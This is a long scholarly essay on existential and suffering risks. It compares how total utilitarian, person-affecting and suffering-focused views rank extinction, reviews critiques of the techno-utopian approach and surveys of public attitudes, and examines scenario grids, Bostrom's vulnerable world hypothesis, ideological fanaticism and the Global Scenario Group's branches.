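Both sides of the dispute over Maxipok measure a future by how much value it contains, so people who disagree about what is valuable will classify the same futures differently. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a good test case, in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Suppose there are always a billion of them and they are content with their lives. This future would then contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives, the same number as Bostrom's conservative estimate.

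### One contented society, three verdicts

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, no matter who has it or when they live. By that standard the contented society is much better than an empty planet, but it falls far short of the 10<sup>32</sup> lives that a civilisation spread across the universe might hold. Suppose a total utilitarian can have this society for certain, or take a gamble that wipes out humanity unless a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance comes off, in which case people settle the universe. If all the lives are equally good, the gamble is worth

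$$10^{-15} \times 10^{32} = 10^{17} \text{ lives}$$

which is ten times as much as the certain society, so the total utilitarian should gamble. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition treats this society and extinction as morally equivalent. Strictly, it only puts them in the same broad class, and a total utilitarian still prefers the society by 10<sup>16</sup> lives. But the gamble shows why the complaint has force, since that preference hardly affects the choice once the larger prize is on offer.

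On a second view, only what happens to people alive now matters, so the verdict depends on how the world reaches the low-technology state. If electricity and medicine fail within a few years and billions die, the outcome is horrific. If people gradually give up industry over several centuries, nobody alive today loses much. The absence of the vast population that would otherwise have existed doesn't count as a loss, because it happens to nobody.

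Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering may prefer the contented society to any other future with people in it. Its people still suffer from toothache, grief and deaths in childbirth, but it can't spread that suffering beyond one planet. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) lists factors that make suffering on an astronomical scale more likely, including some advanced technologies and large-scale space colonisation, and singles out the ability to create vast numbers of new beings. A society without advanced technology has none of these factors.

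### Is extinction the worst outcome?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that "existential risk" wrongly groups extinction with futures full of suffering. It defines suffering risks, or "s-risks", as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The Center's 2017 talk *S-risks* instead compares against a fixed amount, defining s-risks as risks of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

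Such a future needn't look like a dystopia to most of the people in it. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that arises as a by-product of some large project from suffering caused by deliberate cruelty or natural processes. The 2016 essay imagines a future with 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals, to which some event adds 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is miserable, so the event is not an existential catastrophe, but it is still an s-risk because it adds roughly a hundred trillion unhappy beings for every human who has ever lived.

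Whether that future is better than nothing depends on what the essay calls a "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Let $H$ be the number of happy lives, $S$ the number of unhappy ones, and $k$ the number of happy lives that it takes to outweigh one unhappy life. Then

$$V = H - kS, \qquad V > 0 \text{ only if } \frac{H}{S} > k$$

In the example, $H/S$ is ten billion. Someone with a $k$ of one would call the future magnificent, and someone with a $k$ of a trillion would prefer extinction. No finite $k$ is high enough to represent the view that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

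The table ranks four futures. In the "mixed galaxy", one person in ten billion is unhappy, as above, and in the "galactic hell" nearly everyone suffers. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that extinction is quick and painless and happens this century, that the other three futures begin after everyone now alive has died, and that animals don't count.

| View | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
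| Total utilitarianism, with $k$ at one | Mixed galaxy, contented society, extinction, galactic hell |
| Only people alive now count | The three futures with survivors tie; extinction is last |
| Preventing suffering comes first, with a very high $k$ | Extinction, contented society, mixed galaxy, galactic hell |

Extinction ranks third, then last, then first. The tie in the middle row is absurd because it ranks a galactic hell equal to a paradise. Many philosophers drawn to this view therefore amend it so that future people's misery counts against creating them, but their happiness doesn't count in favour. That amendment ranks the hell last and makes the mixed galaxy look much worse.

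The disagreement about extinction is partly factual. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some prominent effective altruists expect the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. The Center thinks this ratio is far too high. It expects more happiness than suffering on average, but with most of the expected happiness in a few unlikely futures, so the median future is less likely to be good. If suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness ($k$ = 1,000), a person who expects a million to one should want humanity to survive, and one who expects ten to one should not. But the Center doesn't recommend extinction. It compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, each a possible future, and wants people who worry about suffering to remove the worst tickets while cooperating with people who want to buy more.

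Knutsson starts from the ethics of imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them. It may be right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this puts pedestrians at risk, but it would be wrong to do so to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This seems right for measures whose only purpose is to bring more happy people into existence. It is less convincing when extinction would involve the killing of eight billion people, because saving them is more like getting the injured person to hospital.

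### The techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* as critics from inside the field. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines total utilitarianism and transhumanism with strong longtermism, the belief that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future. Together these beliefs imply that a technologically mature civilisation could hold enormous value and that failing to reach it would be a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, which individual writers fit more or less closely.

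Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male. These surveys are weak evidence about the general public. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas, and that an unpopular view can be correct. They worry that a small, well-funded group has growing influence over governments while claiming to speak for humanity.

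Their argument about definitions is stronger. If an existential catastrophe is a loss of value, then whoever decides what is valuable also decides what counts as a danger. The revised version of the paper, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), quotes Bostrom's remark that "without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil". He can say this because his definition counts failing to develop technological civilisation as a disaster in itself. Under that definition, a permanent ban on dangerous technologies could never be a safe option, even if it prevented every extinction. Someone who thinks the contented society is a good outcome would weigh the ban against the dangers it removes, and might well support it.

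Cremer and Kemp therefore propose to divide the field into four subjects:

- extinction ethics, which asks how good or bad human extinction would be;
- existential ethics, which asks the same about different forms of society, now and in the deep future;
- the study of what makes global catastrophes more likely;
- the study of what makes human extinction more likely.

The last two suit scientific risk analysis, and researchers could study them without first agreeing on the ideal future. The division would also prevent a common confusion. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one in six estimate for an existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapse and dystopia.

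### Whose potential?

*Democratising Risk* mostly asks who gets to define a good future for humanity, while *Endgame Philosophy* asks whether "humanity" is the right thing to measure. Bostrom's 2002 grid classes genocide as terminal but only local, and he writes that even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy* replies that people who commit genocide are trying to remove some ways of being human from the earth forever, which sounds very like permanently curtailing humanity's potential.

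A people that has been wiped out never recovers, so genocide meets the test of permanence. It fails only the test of scope, because Bostrom treats humanity as a single whole in which others can make up the loss. His 2013 paper includes a graph of world population in which, as he notes, the Holocaust scarcely registers. But a population count can't show the loss of a people, because births elsewhere replace the numbers but not the language or way of life. Someone who considered cultural variety a large part of humanity's potential would find existential losses in the past. The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the hardships that others now dread from climate change.

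The chapter's claim that genocides bring about existential threats to the whole species goes too far, since no past genocide has permanently fixed the rules for everyone. One can accept Bostrom's distinction between losing one people and losing all of them without dismissing the smaller loss as a ripple.

### Can potential stay undefined?

Ord avoids choosing an ideal. As Cremer and Kemp report his view, humanity's potential is the whole set of futures open to it. People should first reduce existential risk to a low level, then take their time deciding which of those futures to choose, in a "Long Reflection". On this account, the contented society has lost nothing unless its members are unable to take up technology again if they want to, which would make it a catastrophe. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg argues similarly in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* that because we don't know what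 lives people will want, we have reason to keep the future open by preventing extinction, stable totalitarianism and the lock-in of values.

Cremer and Kemp answer that people need some idea of humanity's potential before they can tell what threatens it, so they can't put off the whole question until humanity is safe. They also can't keep every option open. Nobody wants to preserve the option of a galactic hell, and a person whose priority is preventing suffering might gladly give up space settlement to rule it out. Cremer and Kemp suspect that the neutral wording hides a preference, because the last chapter of *The Precipice* describes expansion into space admiringly and at length. They prefer Bostrom's open commitment to transhumanism, which readers can at least identify and reject.

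They concede that some risks, such as an asteroid strike, would remove many plausibly good futures at once. Ord's approach works well for those risks, and fairly well for a tyranny that nobody can escape. But we can't use it to judge whether closing off space settlement would be a tragedy, a relief or a matter of indifference.

Moral uncertainty offers another way forward, since people who aren't sure which theory is right can give each one some weight. The difficulty, as in the dispute over Dichotomy, is how to combine them. Suppose somebody is 99% confident that only the eight billion people alive now matter and gives total utilitarianism the remaining 1%. Multiplying each theory's credence by the number of lives it says are at stake gives

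$$0.99 \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 8 \times 10^9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times 10^{32} = 10^{30}$$

The theory this person thinks is almost certainly false wins by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>. Cremer and Kemp also complain that methods of this kind tend to favour total utilitarianism once one assumes large future populations. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions an alternative, a "moral parliament" in which each theory gets votes in proportion to its credibility. Total utilitarianism would then have one seat in a hundred, however large the predicted population. With the amended version of the view centred on present people, all the theories in the table would vote against the galactic hell, so some dystopias would be easy to agree on. The theories would have to bargain over the contented society, and the result would depend on how many seats each had.

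A third option is to take values out of the definition and study only extinction, but Greaves points out that this leaves out other outcomes that would be similarly bad. A permanent tyranny might keep its population steady and healthy for a million years, and a count of deaths would not reveal the problem. Cremer and Kemp's scheme can include such a regime under existential ethics, and they suggest beginning with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. This is sensible, and separating ethics from the study of risk makes the value judgement easier to see. But anyone who wants to estimate the risk of dystopia must still find out from ethicists first which futures count as dystopian.

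Even "extinction" is not an entirely neutral term. Cremer and Kemp want to study the future of *Homo sapiens*, whereas Bostrom's "humanity" includes any intelligent descendants. If everyone's grandchildren chose to become something else, the species would be gone, but we could not judge whether that was a loss without a view about what had mattered in it.

### How a description of the future changes the judgement

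Cremer and Kemp want to know what other people think, as well as what philosophers say each theory implies. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who put them in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad.

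Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One was about zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder about long-term consequences, saying that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The "utopia" version said that any survivors would recover and humanity would then live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

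| Version | British sample (1,251) | US sample (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people outside the field disagreed with Parfit when asked the plain question, but about two thirds or more agreed with him after reading about a wonderful future. These percentages exclude anyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order, including about a third of the Oxford students who were asked the plain version. Counting everyone lowers the British figures to 19% and 67%, so the exclusions don't explain the change.

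In the British sample, the reminder that the future could be long accounts for about half of the rise, and the description of it as splendid seems to account for the rest. This split is only approximate, because recovery is presented as possible in the reminder but as certain in the utopia text. Still, the result fits an earlier survey of 183 Americans by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

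People devoted to reducing existential risk gave much the same answer with or without the description. Perhaps they already had a good future in mind, though only 65 of them answered the final question. The researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, and 14% were women, so they resemble the narrow community Cremer and Kemp describe.

The utopia description that participants read included an end to war and misery, which people of practically every moral view would welcome, including those who give priority to reducing suffering. It didn't mention uploaded minds or settling the stars, so the result doesn't show public support for the techno-utopian approach. None of the five versions described a bad future. If participants had read that the survivors' descendants would live under a permanent tyranny, the share who found extinction uniquely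 bad might have fallen below the 23% who did so with no description of the future.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Another 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest thought it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Philosophers often assign these considerations to rival theories.

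People's priorities also depended on how the question was asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. In another, people compared it with seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate about such questions as well as answer surveys. Deliberation would give people time to question the descriptions they are given, but somebody would still have to write the first version, and in the British experiment a few sentences about the future were enough to turn a 23% minority into a 77% majority.

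## Do technological danger and ideological division work as axes?

The schemes compared so far sort futures by how they end. Planners in business and government more often sort them by the conditions that produce them. They usually use a scenario grid, which combines two or more uncertain factors to give a small set of futures. For humanity's long-run future, two obvious factors are how dangerous technology becomes and how deeply groups disagree about what is good.

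### How planners build a grid

Planners begin with a decision and a date. A port authority might ask whether it will need a second terminal by 2050. Its planners list everything that could change the answer, such as trade policy, fuel prices, ship sizes and the age of the local workforce, then ask how much each item matters and how uncertain it is. The age of the workforce matters, but everyone who will be 40 in 2050 is already alive, so it is much the same in every scenario. The planners drop items that are uncertain but unimportant.

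The planners choose two of the drivers that are important and uncertain. They give each driver two settings, usually near the extremes, and cross them to make four cells. For each cell, they write a story about how the world got there, then check whether a second terminal would be worth having in that world.

Two axes produce four stories, which are few enough to remember, and nobody has to agree on probabilities. But the choice of axes largely determines the result. Ten drivers make 45 possible pairs, and each pair gives a different set of four stories. The Millennium Project's *Exploratory Scenarios* (2012), which a network of futures researchers wrote in 1998, treats choosing the axes as a separate step. The two axes should also vary independently. If one setting of the first rules out a setting of the second, one of the four stories describes an impossible world.

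The grid below is an illustration, not a published scheme. "Technological danger" is how much harm people can do with the available technology. "Value fragmentation" is lasting disagreement between groups about what is good.

| | Low value fragmentation | High value fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low technological danger** | People broadly agree and can survive their mistakes. The world is comfortable and may improve or stagnate. | Rival ways of life compete. There are wars, but civilisation survives them, and people can copy whatever works elsewhere. |
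| **High technological danger** | People agree on strict controls. They avoid disaster but may fix their shared values in place for good. | Rivals race to build weapons, and groups that hate each other can get hold of them. Collapse and extinction are most likely here. |

Each cell of the grid describes conditions that could lead to several outcomes. Placing dystopia at the bottom left, collapse at the bottom right and flourishing somewhere along the top therefore requires a further argument about what those conditions cause. In a united world with terrible weapons, people might control them wisely and stay willing to change their minds, while a safe, divided world might drift into tyranny.

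### Danger does not depend on technology alone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But nobody knew that a bomb would need such materials until physicists had done the research.

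His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when states think their vital security is at stake.
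- People's motives vary widely. Many people pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The economist Robin Hanson responded before the final paper came out, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns about relying too heavily on governance.

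If Bostrom is right about the mechanism, the grid's two axes are hard to separate, whether or not there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that discovers it. The glass-and-battery bomb is deadly only because some people would use it and nobody can stop them. So "technological danger" depends on policing, governance and what people want, and what people want is close to what the ideological division axis is supposed to measure.

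Disagreement about values also matters much less in some of Bostrom's cases than the grid implies.

| Kind of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Role of disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy (type 1) | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb | Small, because a few people with extreme motives are enough |
| Powerful actors gain by destroying (type 2a) | Whichever state launches its missiles first survives | Moderate, though fear of the other side may be enough |
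| Many people each do a little damage (type 2b) | Ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | None needed, because everyone wants the same cheap energy |
| A hidden accident (type 0) | A physics experiment destroys the Earth | None needed, because well-coordinated people would also have gone ahead |

Take the bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, which today means over 8,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to ruin civilisation. One might be enough with a virus, whereas bombs that each destroy a city might take several hundred. Suppose the number needed lies somewhere between 1 and 8,000, with every doubling equally likely. If education or medicine halved the number of would-be destroyers, the risk would fall by only

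$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 8000} \approx 8\%$$

Bostrom suggests 5% or 10%. Winning over most of the extremists achieves little when the few who remain are enough.

In the warming case, disaster can happen even if everyone agrees. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but ruins civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. They could share a religion, a political creed and a love of their grandchildren and still do it. The bottom-left cell of the grid, where people agree and technology is dangerous, is therefore less safe than it looks.

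### The cure moves the world to another cell

Bostrom considers giving up technology altogether and changing what people want, and thinks neither would help much. He concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective policing and global governance strong enough to overrule states, although one of the two would be enough against some dangers. For the policing, he imagines everybody wearing a device around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors all the time. When the software detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the feed and can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, which is less than 1% of world output.

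The surveillance system would have to exist in advance, perhaps on standby. If a blogger published a recipe for mass destruction, the authorities would have only hours or days to respond, which is too little time to build one. Bostrom admits that having the system ready means accepting the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever later controlled it could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis, so it wouldn't necessarily make tyranny more likely overall. He deliberately does not judge whether the proposal as a whole would be desirable.

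Technological danger and ideological division therefore influence each other. Suppose half of all possible worlds develop very dangerous technology, and half are badly divided in their values. If danger and division were unrelated, each of the grid's four cells would contain a quarter of the worlds. But if frightened governments impose one official outlook in four out of five dangerous worlds, then 40% of all worlds are dangerous and united, and only 10% are dangerous and divided. Division can also increase danger, since states that distrust each other have more reason to build terrible weapons. A grid draws all four cells the same size, however many worlds fall into each.

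Bostrom's remedy, global governance, can also work without changing anyone's values. Under his hypothesis, it could come from one superpower dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else. People could still disagree about everything, but they could no longer act on their disagreements in ways that threatened civilisation. Such a world would have highly fragmented values and very little division of power, and the grid cannot show the two separately.

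### Three meanings of fragmentation

People use "fragmentation" to mean disagreement about values, division of power or hostility, but these often don't occur together. Power is divided between Finland and Sweden, but Bostrom uses them as his example of neighbours who don't fear each other. A tolerant country may contain a dozen religions with incompatible ideas of a good life, all under one law. In 1969 the Soviet Union and China were both officially Marxist-Leninist, but their soldiers killed each other on the border. During the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side despite their opposing ideologies.

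The three kinds of fragmentation also call for different remedies. If the danger comes from hostility, treaties, trade and trustworthy inspectors may reduce it without anyone changing their beliefs. If it comes from divided power, the remedy is some form of common authority, with the risks that Bostrom describes. If it comes from disagreement about what is good, people would have to persuade or coerce one another. A planner who labels one end of an axis "high fragmentation" leaves unclear which of these problems the world has.

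### Why the ends of the axis can mislead

Even if fragmentation had a single clear meaning, more of it could make one disaster more likely and another less likely. The following invented figures give the chance that humanity goes extinct or collapses for good, and the chance that it gets locked into a permanent dystopia. No future counts as both, so the two chances can be added.

| Fragmentation | Extinction or permanent collapse | Locked-in dystopia | Total |
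|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 20% | 22% |
| Middle | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| High | 20% | 2% | 22% |

A united world seldom destroys itself, but if its shared outlook is badly wrong, nobody is in a position to correct it. A very divided world is hard for anyone to take over but easy to destroy. A planner whose grid included only these two extremes would find a 22% risk at both and might conclude that division doesn't matter. The grid would omit the safest level of division, which lies between them and has a 14% risk.

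The dip in the middle depends on how quickly each risk changes. If both changed in a straight line, the middle row would have 11% and 11%, and the total would again be 22%. If both stayed high for longer, so that the middle row had, say, 15% and 14%, its total would be 29%, the worst outcome. The example therefore shows only that we can't tell whether moderate fragmentation is best by looking at two settings per factor.

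The best setting also depends on how bad each outcome is. Let a locked-in dystopia be $w$ times as bad as extinction or permanent collapse, and add the two risks with that weight. The middle is better than the low setting if

$$6 + 8w < 2 + 20w, \quad\text{so}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

and better than the high setting if

$$6 + 8w < 20 + 2w, \quad\text{so}\quad w < \tfrac{7}{3}$$

Someone who thinks a dystopia is better than nothing ($w = 0.1$) should prefer a united world, while someone who gives priority to preventing suffering ($w = 10$) should prefer a very divided one.

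The answer also depends on technology. If weaker weapons cut every figure in the first column to a tenth, the totals would be 20.2%, 8.6% and 4%, and the most divided world would be the safest. A grid can capture part of this, because it includes both danger and fragmentation. But the planner would have to stop assuming that one end of the fragmentation axis is the bad end.

### Fanatics in a divided world

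Hostility has the strongest historical case against it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatical ideology by three features that reinforce one another: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. All three are matters of degree, and the most dangerous cases show all of them strongly. Strong conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

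The historical evidence comes from a count of 116 events of deliberate mass killing since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths, and 266 million deaths in all. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. According to the essay, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. The other two are Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War. Overall, fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million deaths, or 69%, and democracies for under 3%.

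Totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of those 174 million deaths. Such regimes suppress disagreement within their borders and concentrate power among very few people. So most of the killing happened where fragmentation, in the sense of either disagreement or dispersed power, was low. Rivalry between groups may have helped fanatics take over, and the wars involved several hostile states. But the death count is much stronger evidence for fearing hostility combined with concentrated power than for fearing disagreement.

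Fanatics can make war more likely in several ways. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two states usually have some agreement that both should prefer to war. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect $60 - 10 = 50$ from war and B can expect $40 - 10 = 30$, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. Now suppose A's leaders believe that God or history is on their side and put their chance at 90%. They expect 80 from war, but B will concede at most 70, so no deal is acceptable to both. If the territory is sacred to both, neither may accept any division of it, whatever the odds of winning.

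An agreement also has to be believable. The essay argues that people tend to believe a fanatic's threats but not his promises, since he thinks his partners are evil. Nazi Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded it less than two years later. Fanatical rulers are also likely to be autocrats, who needn't suffer the consequences of the wars they start. The essay finds that fanaticism worsens four of the five standard causes of war it considers. The exception is the ordinary secrecy and bluffing that all states engage in.

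A fanatic who wins poses a different kind of danger. Because he is certain he is right, he has no reason to leave later generations free to change course, and advanced AI could help him stop them from doing so. An AI that faithfully served its owner would serve him too. Having the AI pursue what its owner would want after learning more and thinking harder, as some people hope it could, might not prevent this. A believer who regards doubt as a sin may want, on reflection, to be more devout, and an AI that took this wish seriously would have no reason to change his mind.

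The essay's evidence about cruel preferences is harder to interpret. A survey of six countries asked whether people should create a hell for evil people if none existed. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed and also said, in other answers, that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. However, only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the criteria for inclusion, the samples were not representative, and the answers had no consequences. The results show that more than a handful of people have such wishes, but they give little idea of how many would act on them.

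### What the count leaves out

People acting on confident mainstream ideologies have also done great harm, often in the name of freedom or progress. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesian soldiers and militias killed between 500,000 and a million people whom they accused of communism. The United States, which presented itself as the defender of liberal democracy, gave them encouragement and intelligence. The fanaticism essay mentions the coups that the United States backed in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. One can answer that anti-communism had become fanatical, and that liberal principles condemn such killings. This answer has some merit, but if every massacre counts as proof that its supporters were fanatics, no massacre could count as evidence against the claim that fanatics cause massacres.

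The solution is to classify each ideology using evidence from before the killing started. The essay does this in a few cases. Hitler set out his racial certainties and his approval of violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took power, and Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Nobody seems to have done this for all 116 events, and the essay acknowledges that many of its classifications are uncertain.

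The choice of what to count matters more. The Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade each killed over 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, so they are not on the list. The count also excludes factory farming and accidental famines. The stated reason for counting only deliberate killing is that a technologically mature civilisation would get whatever it aimed at, so its aims would matter more than its accidents. But slave traders did not need to hate their captives; they wanted money and did not care enough about what happened to the people they sold. Such indifference could survive into a mature civilisation as easily as hatred could. A future society's respectable citizens could own billions of conscious machines and work them miserably without any fanatics being involved, and a broad consensus would make the practice harder to end.

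### The case for staying divided

Bostrom himself gives one of the best arguments against unity. A world government would create a "single point of failure". If a bad enough ideology captured it, the new rulers might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. While states remain separate, people can compare systems if they can see how their neighbors live. North and South Korea started from the same point in the mid-twentieth century, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times as rich. Division also gives people somewhere to go. Many of the scientists the Nazis drove out helped the countries that defeated Germany.

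There is also a moral argument for ideological diversity. A society with many outlooks is more likely to discover moral truths if they exist. Even if they don't, principles that survive criticism from many sides are more widely acceptable. People who disagree may also strike bargains that give each side most of what it wants. The fanaticism essay accepts this reasoning in general but doubts that it applies to fanatics, who may see bargaining as treason and whose aims may require destroying the other party. It still warns against trying to strip fanatics of all power whatever the consequences, because that would risk the wars it is meant to avoid.

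How much protection does division give? Suppose a world government has a 20% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. Compare it with ten equal and independent powers, each of which has the same 20% chance. The chance that all ten fall is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 1 \text{ in } 10 \text{ million}$$

which seems a huge improvement. But the chance that at least one falls is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and on average a fifth of the world still ends up under tyranny. Division has turned a small chance of losing everything into a near certainty of losing something. For it to lower the expected loss, the ten powers have to learn from one another, offer refuge or restrain each other, so that each one's chance drops below 20%. They also have to avoid destroying one another.

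That partial loss could be enormous. The fanaticism essay considers a lasting division in which fanatics keep only 1% of the accessible universe. If civilisation can reach about 20 billion galaxies, that is 200 million galaxies. Their neighbours might be unable to intervene, because defence could be much easier than attack, or might not care enough to try. North Korea has survived beside richer and stronger countries partly because it can threaten to do them terrible damage. Someone who most wants to prevent suffering might prefer to gamble on a single world government being decent, while someone who mainly fears losing every good future should prefer the division.

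### Branches instead of axes

The Global Scenario Group, an international team of sustainability researchers, starts instead from the world's present patterns and trends (Gallopín, Hammond and colleagues, *Branch Points*, 1997). It describes three classes of scenario for how the world could develop. In Conventional Worlds, society continues much as it is; in Barbarization, it changes fundamentally for the worse; and in Great Transitions, it changes fundamentally for the better. Each class contains two scenarios, and the table describes all six by their values and by what their institutions can do.

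| Scenario | Prevailing values | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Market Forces (Conventional Worlds) | Growth and consumption, as now | Governments leave most problems to free markets |
| Policy Reform (Conventional Worlds) | Much as now, with more concern for poverty and nature | Governments coordinate large reforms |
| Breakdown (Barbarization) | People look after their own group | Too weak to keep order |
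| Fortress World (Barbarization) | The powerful look after themselves | Strong enough to protect rich enclaves and keep everyone else out |
| Eco-communalism (Great Transitions) | Local community and living with less | Strong locally, weak globally |
| New Sustainability Paradigm (Great Transitions) | Solidarity, and wellbeing before consumption | Strong globally |

All the branches in this scheme begin with much the same pressures and differ in how people respond, so danger isn't an axis. Resilience's *Journey to Earthland*, an extract from a later account of the scheme, describes how Barbarization could follow from Conventional Worlds. Social division, conflict, economic failure and climate change arrive together and overwhelm both the markets and the governments meant to correct them. The result is Breakdown if nobody restores order, or Fortress World if an elite restores it for its own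 benefit.

This fits Bostrom's argument better than the grid does, since he too argues that disaster depends on what institutions can do. It also separates two futures that the grid combines. Breakdown and Fortress World can both arise from the same divided and dangerous world, depending on whether anybody has the power to impose order. These scenarios only partly match the three-way typology. Breakdown resembles collapse and Fortress World resembles dystopia, but neither has to be permanent, and Conventional Worlds has no equivalent in a list of final outcomes.

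In 2022 the group's successor held a forum to ask which of the six had come about. The opening essay, the Great Transition Initiative's *Which Future Are We Living In?*, argues that as Conventional Worlds falter, they allow both Barbarization and Great Transitions to begin. Gallopín (2022), in *Trending Troubles*, wrote that the world was stuck in Market Forces, with some progress on Policy Reform, but not enough. Speth (2022), in *Short-Term Action for Long-Term Change*, saw a mixture of all six almost everywhere but agreed that Market Forces dominated. Banuri (2022), in *The Coming Struggle*, thought that Conventional Worlds still mattered and that the threat of Fortress World and Breakdown was growing.

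The rough agreement is mildly encouraging, because a useful scheme should lead different people to put the same world in the same category. But Gallopín helped write the original scenarios and Banuri joined the group in 1998, so they were hardly independent judges. Speth's answer also poses a problem for mutually exclusive categories. If every scenario is present somewhere, choosing a single label for the world depends on how one weighs its parts.

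Lautensach (2022) forecasts that mixture in *Patchwork World Descending*. He sees the world becoming less sustainable, people becoming less able to act together to stop this, and societies fragmenting. He expects a few small fortresses supported by the land around them, and beyond them a patchwork of communities ranging from Breakdown to Eco-communalism. In his account, fragmentation makes several collapses highly likely because nobody coordinates a response, but it also leaves local communities as the main places where people might live decently. As evidence that such communities can work, he cites a network of about 10,000 ecovillages.

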